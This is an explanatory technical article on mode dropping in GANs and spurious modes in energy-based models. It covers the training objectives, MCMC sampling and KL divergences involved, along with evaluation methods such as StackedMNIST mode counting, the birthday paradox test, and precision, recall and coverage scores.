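# Mode dropping in GANs and spurious modes in energy-based models

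## Two kinds of generative model and two kinds of error

A generative model is a statistical model that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as images, speech or text. It can go wrong in two opposite ways. Mode dropping means the model fails to produce some of what its training data contain. A spurious mode is something the model regularly produces that is not in the data. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have a reputation for dropping modes, and energy-based models have one for producing spurious modes.

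Both errors are mismatches between the data distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$, and a model's estimate of it. The training examples come from $p_{\text{data}}$. For photographs or handwriting, nobody can write this distribution down, and we have only a finite set of samples. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) uses "generative model" for any model that learns an estimate of the data distribution from samples. The estimate may be a formula that returns a probability for any given $x$, or only a way to produce samples. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) points out that the training examples come with no procedure for drawing new ones. GANs and energy-based models learn different things to supply that procedure.

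### Modes, dropped and spurious

A mode is a region where a probability distribution concentrates. In a collection of handwritten digits, each digit class is a mode, or perhaps several if a 7 with a crossbar counts separately from a 7 without. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) compares modes to islands of high probability in vast seas of improbable configurations. For images, these improbable configurations include almost every random arrangement of pixels, which looks like static. *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) formally defines a mode as a set of images within some distance $\alpha$ of a reference image. The number of modes then depends on $\alpha$. A small value makes every style of handwriting its own mode, while a large one merges the 4s with the 9s.

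Suppose two models are trained on data containing the ten digits in equal shares. The first produces convincing examples of every digit except 4, which it never produces. This model has dropped a mode. Each output looks genuine, so the fault shows only across many outputs. The second model produces all ten digits, but one output in ten is a cleanly drawn symbol, such as a loop with two tails, that nobody would read as a digit. This symbol is a spurious mode, which *Confronting the Partition Function*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, defines as a region with high probability under the model and low probability under the data distribution. Because probabilities sum to one, the tenth that goes to the symbol also leaves the real digits with 9% each on average, instead of 10%. One model can have both faults.

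Mode collapse is a related fault, and the literature often uses the term to mean mode dropping. It occurs when a model that turns a random input $z$ into an output gives nearly the same output for many different inputs. Complete collapse is rare, according to Goodfellow; partial collapse is common, and a typical symptom is a batch of pictures showing the same dog from several angles. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in a footnote to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that collapse and dropping are technically distinct, then use the terms interchangeably.

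Mode collapse and mode dropping can each occur without the other. If a generator writes every digit but draws each one the same way every time, it has collapsed without dropping a mode. A generator that never writes a 4 has dropped a mode, even if its other nine digits are varied. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, produced collapse without dropping by training small GANs on points spread around a ring. With a standard stabilising penalty, the generator scored 0.948 on recall, which measures whether generated samples reach the real points, but only 0.372 on coverage, which is sensitive to how evenly they populate the ring. Adding a term that penalises many-to-one mappings raised coverage to 0.841 but barely changed recall, so fixing one fault may not fix the other.

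### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two neural networks. The generator $G$ takes noise $z$ from a simple distribution $p_z$, such as a Gaussian, and outputs $x = G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an $x$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the data and not from the generator. A single value function scores the game:

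$$V(D,G) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log D(x)\right]}_{\text{score on data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}\!\left[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\right]}_{\text{score on generated samples}}.$$

$V$ is large when $D$ is close to 1 on data and close to 0 on generated samples. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it, which gives the minimax problem $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$. In practice, training alternates between one or more gradient steps on $D$ and one step on $G$, with a new batch of samples for each step.

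If the generator stands still and its outputs have distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

$D^*$ equals 1 for a genuine 4 that the generator never produces, 0 for a symbol that only the generator produces, and ½ wherever the two distributions agree. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against this discriminator $V$ reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, so the ideal solution of the game contains neither error. Their convergence guarantee does not carry over to real training, because their argument adjusts $p_g$ directly as a function, whereas real training adjusts the weights of a network.

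The generator's half of the game comes in two common forms:

$$L_{\text{minimax}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))], \qquad L_{\text{non-saturating}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D(G(z))].$$

The minimax loss follows directly from $V$, but it is almost flat early in training, when the generated samples look nothing like data and $D$ is close to 0 on them. If $D = \sigma(a)$, where $a$ is the discriminator's raw score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then the derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, and the derivative of $-\log D$ is $-(1-D)$. When $D = 0.01$, the derivative has size 0.01 for the minimax loss and 0.99 for the non-saturating loss, in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended the non-saturating loss for this reason, and noted that it leaves the fixed point of the training dynamics unchanged.

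After training, the discriminator is no longer needed. Generating a new sample requires only one draw of $z$ and one pass through $G$, and this speed is the GAN's lasting attraction. However, *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) notes that GANs have often scaled less well than diffusion models, which refine noise over many steps, and autoregressive models, which build an output piece by piece. A GAN also does not provide a density, so we cannot use the generator to look up how probable a given picture of a 4 is. The only way to learn whether the generator has dropped the 4s is to draw many samples and look for them.

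### Energy-based models

An energy-based model (EBM) works from the other end. It has a network $E_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, that assigns every possible $x$ a single number, its energy. Low energy means high probability:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \int \exp(-E_\theta(u))\,du.$$

The constant $Z_\theta$, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. The energy does not have to be normalized, so almost any regression network can serve as $E_\theta$. Song and Kingma (2021) count this as the family's main advantage in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. Comparing the probabilities of two inputs is easy because $Z_\theta$ cancels: $p_\theta(a)/p_\theta(b) = \exp(E_\theta(b) - E_\theta(a))$. For example, a 4 whose energy is 2 units below that of a scribble is about 7.4 times as probable. An absolute probability requires $Z_\theta$,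 which is usually infeasible to compute. Even for 28 by 28 binary images, the sum that defines $Z_\theta$ has $2^{784}$ terms, about $10^{236}$.

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses $\theta$ to make the average log-probability of the training data as high as possible. The gradient of that objective turns out not to need $Z_\theta$ itself:

$$\begin{aligned}
\log p_\theta(x) &= -E_\theta(x) - \log Z_\theta \\
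\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta &= \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int \nabla_\theta \exp(-E_\theta(u))\,du = -\int p_\theta(u)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(u)\,du \\
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[-\log p_\theta(x)] &= \int p_{\text{data}}(u)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(u)\,du - \int p_\theta(u)\,\nabla_\theta E_\theta(u)\,du.
\end{aligned}$$

Training steps against this gradient, which has two terms. The positive phase, the term over the data, lowers the energy of training examples. The negative phase, the term over the model's own distribution, raises the energy of points to which the model currently assigns high probability. Without the negative phase, training could lower the energy everywhere and learn nothing. When the model matches the data, the phases cancel on average and the model stops changing.

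The negative phase is hard to compute because it is an average over $p_\theta$, which weights each $x$ by a probability that nobody can compute. It can be estimated by sampling, and even one fair sample from the model gives an unbiased estimate. In the earlier example, the model draws a loop with two tails. This symbol never occurs in the data, so the positive phase has no example of it to act on, and training raises its energy only when it appears among the negative samples. Fair sampling would produce the symbol as often as its probability warrants, and training would then correct the error, but the short chains that practitioners use may never reach it.

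### Markov chains and mixing

An energy function ranks candidates and gives no direct recipe for drawing one. The usual remedy is a Markov chain, a procedure that repeatedly replaces the current $x$ with a random new one whose distribution depends only on the current $x$. With a suitable rule, the distribution of $x$ approaches $p_\theta$ as the steps accumulate; the general method goes by the name Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). For energy-based models of images the common choice is Langevin dynamics:

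$$x^{k+1} = x^k - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x^k) + \epsilon\, z^k, \qquad z^k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $z^k$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The gradient term moves $x$ toward lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling in the nearest local minimum. $Z_\theta$ does not appear because it does not depend on $x$. Under some regularity conditions, the chain samples exactly from $p_\theta$ in the limit of infinitely many infinitely small steps. A finite step size introduces an error, which a Metropolis–Hastings step can correct by accepting or rejecting each proposed move according to a computed probability. Sampling is less exact in practice. For example, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, run 40 steps during training and tune the step size and the noise separately, which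 they describe as efficient but biased.

A chain mixes when it moves between modes and visits each in its right proportion. The low-probability gaps between modes make this difficult. A chain may make one improbable move, but crossing a wide gap takes many in a row. Ten moves with a one-in-ten chance each all succeed only once in ten billion attempts. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) explains that models become harder to sample as they improve. Early in training, a poor model spreads its probability widely, and chains move around easily. As the model improves, its probability concentrates around the data, leaving little in the gaps.

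*Denoising MCMC for Accelerating Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) reports an experiment in which fifty Langevin chains all started in the same mode of a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians centred on small colour photographs. The chains never left that mode, and a larger step size made them diverge. The gradients were exact, so errors in a learned model cannot explain the failure. A sampler that also varied the level of noise in the image covered all 1,000 modes by step 432.

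Even a chain that explores its own mode perfectly gives no information about the weight of the others. *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* (2023) shows this for two modes with no overlap. Halving the probability of one mode adds the constant $\log 2$ to the energy throughout that mode, and a constant has no gradient, so Langevin dynamics behaves identically whether the modes have equal weight or one has 99% of it. The distribution defined by an energy-based model can therefore differ greatly from the distribution of samples that a finite chain returns, and either can contain errors that the other lacks.

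### A tendency with exceptions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it changes when its arguments trade places:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] \\
\text{reverse:}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) &= \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right].
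\end{aligned}$$

Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL, since the two objectives differ only by a term that does not involve $\theta$. The forward KL penalises dropped modes heavily, while the reverse KL penalises spurious ones.

In *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) write that maximum-likelihood models, including energy-based ones, often assign probability to regions with no data, while GANs are notorious for missing modes. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls the silent loss of modes the central concern with adversarial training.

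This contrast has exceptions. GANs also produce things that no dataset contains, such as Goodfellow's example of a cow with the body plan of both a four-legged and a two-legged animal. They can also avoid dropping modes. Huang and colleagues trained small GANs on StackedMNIST, a benchmark whose images each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 modes that a classifier can count. With two gradient penalties, the generator covered 693 modes using the classic loss and all 1,000 using a loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

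The exceptions on the energy-based side come from sampling. Using chains of 60 steps, the largest model of Lee and colleagues generates photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with an FID of 3.82. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Longer chains made individual images more recognisable but worsened the FID, because the samples became concentrated in the most probable modes, with fewer in the rarer ones.

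## Measuring missing modes and spurious modes

Most people first judge an image generator by looking at a sheet of its samples, which is a poor way to find missing modes. If the data have 1,000 modes and the sheet holds 64 pictures, at least 936 modes are absent from it even when the generator is perfect. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, add that dropping modes generally helps the pictures look good, because the generator can use its capacity for the most common modes. They trained four versions of a GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Samples from the four versions looked equally good, although other measurements showed that some versions were more diverse. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, raises the same concern about tests in which people try to tell generated images from real ones, because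 a model can do well on them while covering only a small part of the data.

### Counting modes with StackedMNIST

One remedy is to train on data whose modes are known in advance, such as the 1,000 digit combinations of StackedMNIST. The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, and each StackedMNIST image has one randomly chosen digit in each colour channel (red, green and blue). Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, train on 128,000 such images. The test then runs as follows:

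1. Draw $N$ samples from the generator, usually about 26,000.
2. Run a digit classifier, trained beforehand on MNIST, on each colour channel. The three labels, such as 4-0-7, name the sample's mode.
3. Count the modes that received at least one sample.
4. Compute the share $q_i$ of samples in each mode, and the KL divergence from these shares to the uniform distribution.

The divergence has a simple form:

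$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} q_i \log(1000\,q_i) = \log 1000 - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the shares. This is the reverse KL, with the model first, so it stays finite when some modes are empty. The forward KL would be infinite as soon as one mode had no samples.

The KL is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of modes, $1000 \times \exp(-\mathrm{KL})$, which is the number of equally common modes that would give the same KL. Kumar and colleagues tested WGAN-GP, a widely used GAN variant with a gradient penalty on its discriminator. It produced 959 modes with a KL of 0.73, equivalent to about 482 equally common modes. If the 959 modes had been equally common, the KL would have been only $\log(1000/959) = 0.04$, so nearly all of the divergence comes from their uneven frequencies. The gap was much wider in one experiment by Metz and colleagues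 with very small discriminators, where the best version produced 327 modes on average, but its average KL of 4.66 corresponds to about 9 effective modes.

A mode counts as found if it receives even one sample, so the count doesn't show how unevenly a generator covers the modes. On StackedMNIST, each mode's fair share of 26,000 samples is 26. A mode that the generator produces at a tenth of the proper rate receives 2.6 samples on average, and has a 93% chance of counting as found. With the 50,000 samples that *Mode Penalty Generative Adversarial Network with adapted Auto-encoder* (2020) uses, the chance is over 99%, so counts from different sample sizes are not comparable. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) uses a stricter rule for synthetic data, counting a mode only if the number of samples close to its centre is at least 1% of its fair share. With 26,000 samples on StackedMNIST,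 1% of the fair share is less than one sample, so the threshold would have to be much higher to make a difference.

Classifier errors can also make empty modes appear filled. Suppose a generator never puts a 4 in the red channel, which removes 100 modes, and the classifier misreads 0.5% of its red digits as 4s. Then 130 of 26,000 samples are assigned to the missing modes, and about 73 of the 100 count as found. These errors affect the KL less. It would be about 0.085 before any sampling error, which is high enough to make the problem clear.

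Neither number measures variety within a mode. A generator that had memorised one image per combination and drew them evenly would get a perfect score. The numbers also don't detect spurious modes, because the classifier must give every image one of ten labels. It might label a loop with two tails as an 8. For ordinary MNIST, *IID-GAN* (2021) adds an eleventh category for samples on which the classifier's highest probability is below 0.75, but this misses bad digits that the classifier labels confidently.

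Results also depend heavily on the networks. Metz and colleagues found that GANs of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without any special treatment, so they shrank the networks to make the test harder. WGAN-GP shows how much the set-up matters. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* (2024) found no missing modes in five runs, while Lin and colleagues deliberately used small networks and found most modes missing:

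| WGAN-GP as tested by | Modes found | KL | Effective modes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN* | 1,000 | 0.034 | 967 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 959 | 0.73 | 482 |
| Lin and colleagues | 314 | 2.44 | 87 |

A score copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better. Averages can also mislead. In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov GAN*, a standard GAN averaged 808 modes over five runs, but four of the runs found about 985 and the other failed to converge and found 98.

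### How close to zero the KL can get

Even a perfect model does not score a KL of zero, because a finite number of samples never falls exactly evenly across the modes. When the shares are close to uniform,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{(q_i - 1/1000)^2}{1/1000}.$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $2N$ gives Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which averages 999 when all 1,000 modes are equally likely. A perfect model therefore has an average KL of about $999/(2N)$. This is 0.019 for the 26,000 samples in *VEEGAN* (2017) and *PacGAN*, and almost the same for the 25,600 that Metz and colleagues drew. It drops to 0.010 with 50,000 samples, so drawing more samples can improve a paper's reported KL even if the model stays the same.

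The best published scores are near this limit. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reports a KL of 0.03 from 25,600 samples, and the two best scores in a comparison by Huang and colleagues are 0.029 and 0.031. These scores correspond to about 970 effective modes, whereas a perfect model tested on 26,000 samples would show 981. Scores at that sample size vary by roughly 0.001 between draws, which is too little to explain the gap between the published scores and the limit. However, a difference of 0.002 between two models is too small to justify preferring one of them.

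A larger version of the test is harder to saturate. Kumar and colleagues stacked four digits to make 10,000 modes and drew 260,000 samples, which keeps the KL expected from sampling error alone at 0.019. WGAN-GP found 9,538 of those modes, with a KL of 0.91, which corresponds to about 4,000 effective modes.

### The birthday paradox test

For photographs of faces, nobody has a list of modes to check off. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, instead estimate how many different images a generator can produce. Their method relies on the birthday paradox: in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Similarly, duplicates turn up in surprisingly small batches when a generator has a limited repertoire. The procedure has four steps:

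1. Draw a batch of $s$ images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Have a person look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to estimate how often a batch contains a duplicate.

If the generator spreads its output evenly over $n$ distinct images, each pair matches with probability $1/n$. A batch contains about $s^2/2$ pairs, so

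$$P(\text{duplicate}) \approx 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{s^2}{2n}\right).$$

This probability reaches one half when $n \approx 0.72\,s^2$, which Arora and Zhang round to $s^2$. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the output falls on the $n$ images, both members of a pair must land there, and the exponent becomes $-\rho^2 s^2/2n$. (Their theorem has $\rho$ where it should have $\rho^2$, which overstates the chance of a duplicate.)

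On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, at least half of the 400-image batches generated by DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, contained duplicates. This suggests that DCGAN can produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, which trains an encoder alongside the generator, produced duplicates this often only when batches reached 1,000 images, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

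Diversity also varied between classes within a single model. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 with class labels, Arora and Zhang found that duplicates became likely at a batch size of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but at only 50 for cars and frogs. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of about 2,500 distinct cars, fewer than the 6,000 photographs of cars in the dataset.

They also found that the diversity of DCGAN's faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with 20 batches of 1,024 faces for each discriminator, and three reviewers decided by majority vote whether a batch contained duplicates. The share of batches with duplicates was 100% for the original discriminator, 42% for one 4 times as large, 86% at 16 times and 65% at 25 times. The smallest discriminator was clearly the worst, but results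 did not improve steadily with size among the larger three.

A generator can produce duplicates even when it has many distinct outputs. If it produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 has about a 61% chance of containing a duplicate. Arora and Zhang accept this limitation because they consider such an uneven distribution a fault in itself. A more serious problem is that the test passes a generator that draws millions of different sheep and no horses, because it never compares the output with the data's modes. Arora and Zhang also could not get a clear result for variational autoencoders (VAEs), models that decode a random code into an image, because the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

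The test also revealed a spurious mode. For a DCGAN trained on bedroom photographs, the most similar pairs were corrupted images that shared a fixed pattern of noise. Arora and Zhang counted 43 such images in a batch of 900, about 5%.

### Finding out what is missing

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) look for objects that a generator leaves out of scenes, which the number of distinct images does not show. They run a segmentation network on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training images to label every pixel with one of 336 classes, such as curtain or person. They then compare the average area that each class occupies in the two sets.

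A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated images in which people, cars and fences took up less of the picture than in the real photographs. The same comparison for bedrooms showed that WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. The later StyleGAN matched the real images on those objects but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. Two random sets of 10,000 real bedroom images differed only slightly, so sampling noise does not explain the larger gaps.

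To summarise the comparison in one number, Bau and colleagues adapt the formula for FID:

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the pixel counts for each class in generated ($g$) and training ($t$) images. FID applies the same formula to the features of an image classifier, but only the pixel-count distance can be traced to particular objects. This distance was 428 for WGAN-GP and 23 for StyleGAN.

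Reconstructing a single photograph can show what a generator leaves out. Metz and colleagues searched for the input $z$ whose output came closest to a given training image, reasoning that a generator cannot reproduce an image from a mode it has dropped. But this search often fails for deep generators, even on images they produced themselves. Bau and colleagues therefore search only over the input to the later layers of the network. If those layers cannot produce an image, the whole generator cannot produce it either. In the reconstructed church photographs, the building remained, but plausible background had replaced large human figures. Because the generator left people out rather than drawing them badly, a person looking at its samples would see nothing wrong.

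The method depends on the segmentation network's list of classes, so it would not detect that every generated curtain looked the same, or that a style of architecture was missing. Average areas can also match by accident, for example when a generator produces half as many people at twice the size.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Precision and recall are more general measures that don't require known modes or a list of objects. Precision is the share of generated samples that look like real data, and recall is the share of real data that the generator could have produced. Spurious outputs should lower precision, and missing modes should lower recall. FID combines both kinds of error into one number.

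In practice, both measures need a definition of "look like". The usual approach turns every image into a vector of features with a pretrained network and draws a ball around each vector. With real vectors $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and generated vectors $f_1,\dots,f_M$, two common scores for missing modes are

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\#\{i : \lVert r_i - f_j\rVert \le \eta_j \text{ for some } j\}}{N}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{\#\{i : \lVert r_i - f_j\rVert \le \rho_i \text{ for some } j\}}{N}.$$

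The radius $\eta_j$ is the distance from $f_j$ to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $r_i$ to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the fraction of real images that lie in a ball around a generated image, and coverage is the fraction of real images whose own ball contains a generated image. Exchanging the two sets in the recall formula gives precision.

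Outliers are a known weakness of precision and recall. An isolated point is far from its neighbours, so its ball is large. A single outlying generated image can make many real images count as recalled, and an outlying real image can make many generated images count as precise. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) gives a small example with an outlier in the real data, where precision is a perfect 1 and density, which counts how many real balls contain each generated sample, is 1.25. Density reflects the outlier, but a score above 1 is hard to interpret.

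Coverage doesn't use balls around generated points, but it still counts a real image as covered when a single generated image is closer than its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. If a generator produces a mode at a fraction $f$ of its proper rate, then among real and generated images together, each neighbour of a real image from that mode is real with probability $1/(1+f)$. The image is uncovered only if its $k$ nearest neighbours are all real, so the expected coverage of the mode is $1-(1+f)^{-k}$. With $k=5$, this is 0.97 when the mode has its proper weight and 0.87 when it has half, so losing half of a mode lowers its score by only about a tenth.

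*CADMA* (2026) corrects this by pairing each real image with at most one generated image inside its ball and using each generated image at most once. The score is $N_{\text{mat}}/N$, where $N_{\text{mat}}$ is the largest possible number of pairs. If a mode has 100 real images and only 10 generated ones, at most 10 of the real images can be paired, however many balls the generated images fall into. The method also caps each radius at the average radius, which reduces the effect of outliers.

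*CADMA* tests the scores by deliberately removing modes. One experiment uses a mixture of seven Gaussians and gradually moves generated points from six of them into the seventh, so the share of data with a matching generated point falls steadily from 1 to 1/7. Another splits real CIFAR-10 photographs into two equal sets, treats one as if a model had generated it, and moves its images from nine classes into the tenth. Several established scores stayed high even after most of the images had moved. On CIFAR-10, recall was off by 0.25 on average and coverage by 0.24, compared with 0.04 for the paired score and 0.05 for clipped coverage, an earlier refinement.

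However, part of this gap depends on which score counts as correct. The experiments gradually empty all the affected modes at the same time, so every mode keeps some samples until the end. If recall means the share of real data that the generator could produce, it should stay at 1 for most of the experiment. The high scores are wrong only if recall is expected to reflect whether modes appear in their proper proportions, which usually matters in training but which recall was not defined to measure.

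*CADMA* also splits the failures into two further scores, whose names can mislead. Its "mode dropping" score is coverage minus the paired score, so it measures modes that are present but too rare, and excludes modes with no samples at all. Among generators of bedroom images, Projected-GAN has a coverage of only 0.29, against 0.70 for the diffusion model DDPM, so most of the real bedrooms have no Projected-GAN image nearby. The dropping score leaves these bedrooms out, and Projected-GAN therefore gets a lower, seemingly better, dropping score than DDPM (0.18 against 0.26). The "mode collapse" score measures an excess of samples in one region, and cannot show whether many inputs $z$ led to the same output.

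The pairing also identifies individual images to inspect. It showed that StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10 generated too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no roosters or old-fashioned aircraft.

None of these scores is safe to use alone. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested existing metrics on simple checks with fixed pass criteria, and every metric failed many of them. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, proposed clipped versions of density and coverage in response. When they reran the benchmark with its original code, seven of the earlier verdicts changed because the random seeds differed, so some passes and failures are marginal. All the scores also depend on the feature network. If it gives two kinds of image nearly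 the same features, no score computed from those features can detect that one kind is missing.

### Spurious modes in an energy function

Precision works well enough for a GAN, because its generator samples directly from the model's distribution. With an energy-based model, the samples from a short Markov chain may all look good even though the energy function has a spurious mode that the chain never reached.

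Kumar and colleagues found that whether spurious modes appear in samples can depend on how the chain moves. They trained an energy function together with a generator, then ran chains through pixel space and through the generator's input space. The pixel-space chains mixed poorly and drifted into spurious modes, while the input-space chains changed the content of the image and showed no spurious modes. Both used the same energy function, so someone who saw only the input-space samples would have thought the function had no spurious modes.

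Xiao, Kreis and colleagues (2020), in *VAEBM*, combined a VAE with an energy function that lowers the probability of unrealistic images. Chains of 16 steps produced good images, but most longer chains stayed near one mode, so their samples provide little information about the rest of the energy function. Running chains far longer than in training is a more direct check, although a chain that does not mix can still miss a distant mode.

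Likelihood is a poor measure of spurious modes. Borji describes a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from a bad one 99% of the time. Almost every sample is bad, yet the log-likelihood of real data is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ lower than under the good model alone. That difference is negligible for images, whose log-likelihoods often run to thousands. Computing the likelihood of an energy-based model also requires the partition function.

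Xiao and colleagues use out-of-distribution detection as an indirect test for spurious modes. They train a model on CIFAR-10, then compute its unnormalised log-probability for CIFAR-10 test images and for images from other sources. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 test image scores higher than a random image from another source. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The partition function isn't needed because it shifts every log-probability by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

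| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VAE alone | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Earlier energy-based model (IGEBM) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| VAE with energy function (VAEBM) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Adding the energy function improved every score, which fits the claim that it removes probability from unrealistic images. The improvement was smallest for blended images and CIFAR-100's photographs of other objects, the foreign images closest to the training data.

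Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST, leaving one digit out of training and treating it as the anomaly. With the 4s left out, their model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for a VAE. On network-traffic records, they ranked examples by the steepness of the energy function instead of its value. Steepness can work for detecting anomalies, but it is a weaker test for spurious modes because the energy is flat at the bottom of every mode, however much probability the mode holds.

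Out-of-distribution detection can only find spurious modes that resemble the foreign images chosen for the test. It would miss loops with two tails, for example, because no standard dataset contains them. More fundamentally, the AUROC compares probability densities at single points, but the total probability of a spurious mode also depends on its volume. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a region twice as wide as the data in every dimension has $2^{3072}$, or about $e^{2129}$, times the volume. Even if the density there were lower by a factor of $e^{1000}$, the region would hold almost all of the model's probability, and the AUROC would still be a perfect 1.

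A model can also score a low AUROC without having a spurious mode. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but samples almost never fall near it because the volume there is so small. If the data came from this Gaussian and the foreign images all lay at the centre, a model that had learned the distribution exactly would score an AUROC of 0. A low score is therefore a reason to look for a spurious mode, but it doesn't establish that one exists.

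## Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

A model that matched the data exactly would have neither dropped nor spurious modes, so reducing one error does not by definition raise the other. The conflict arises when a model cannot match the data, or when training stops before it does. The training objective can then penalize one error far more than the other. A generator that varies smoothly with its input may also have to leave out a mode or produce samples between modes. An experiment with 187 autoencoders, a different kind of model, found a similar conflict.

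### What each KL divergence penalises

A simple case shows how differently the two KL divergences treat the two errors. Suppose the data's modes are completely separate, with $p_{\text{data}} = 0$ everywhere between them. Model A reproduces every mode in the right proportion but spends a share $s$ of its probability on spurious modes, so its density on the real modes is $(1-s)\,p_{\text{data}}$. Model B has no spurious modes but keeps only the modes that hold a share $r$ of the data. Its density is $p_{\text{data}}/r$ on those modes and zero on the rest. Then

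$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_A) &= \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{(1-s)\,p_{\text{data}}}\right] = -\log(1-s), & \mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) &= \infty, \\
\mathrm{KL}(p_B\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) &= \mathbb{E}_{p_B}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}/r}{p_{\text{data}}}\right] = -\log r, & \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_B) &= \infty.
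\end{aligned}$$

The infinite values come from dividing by a density of zero. If one in five of model A's samples is spurious, its forward KL is only 0.22. If model B drops half the data, its reverse KL is 0.69. If it drops a single mode with 1% of the data, its reverse KL is 0.01, so anyone tracking only the reverse KL during training would hardly notice the loss of a rare mode.

A neural network seldom gives a mode a probability of exactly zero, so the penalties that are infinite in theory are finite in practice, and can even be small. If a model produces a 1% mode only once in a million samples, the forward KL is about 0.08, less than model A's 0.22. The penalty can be much larger for images, because the model's density at an image from a dropped mode may be lower than the data's by a factor of $e^{1000}$. A 1% mode then adds about 10 to the forward KL.

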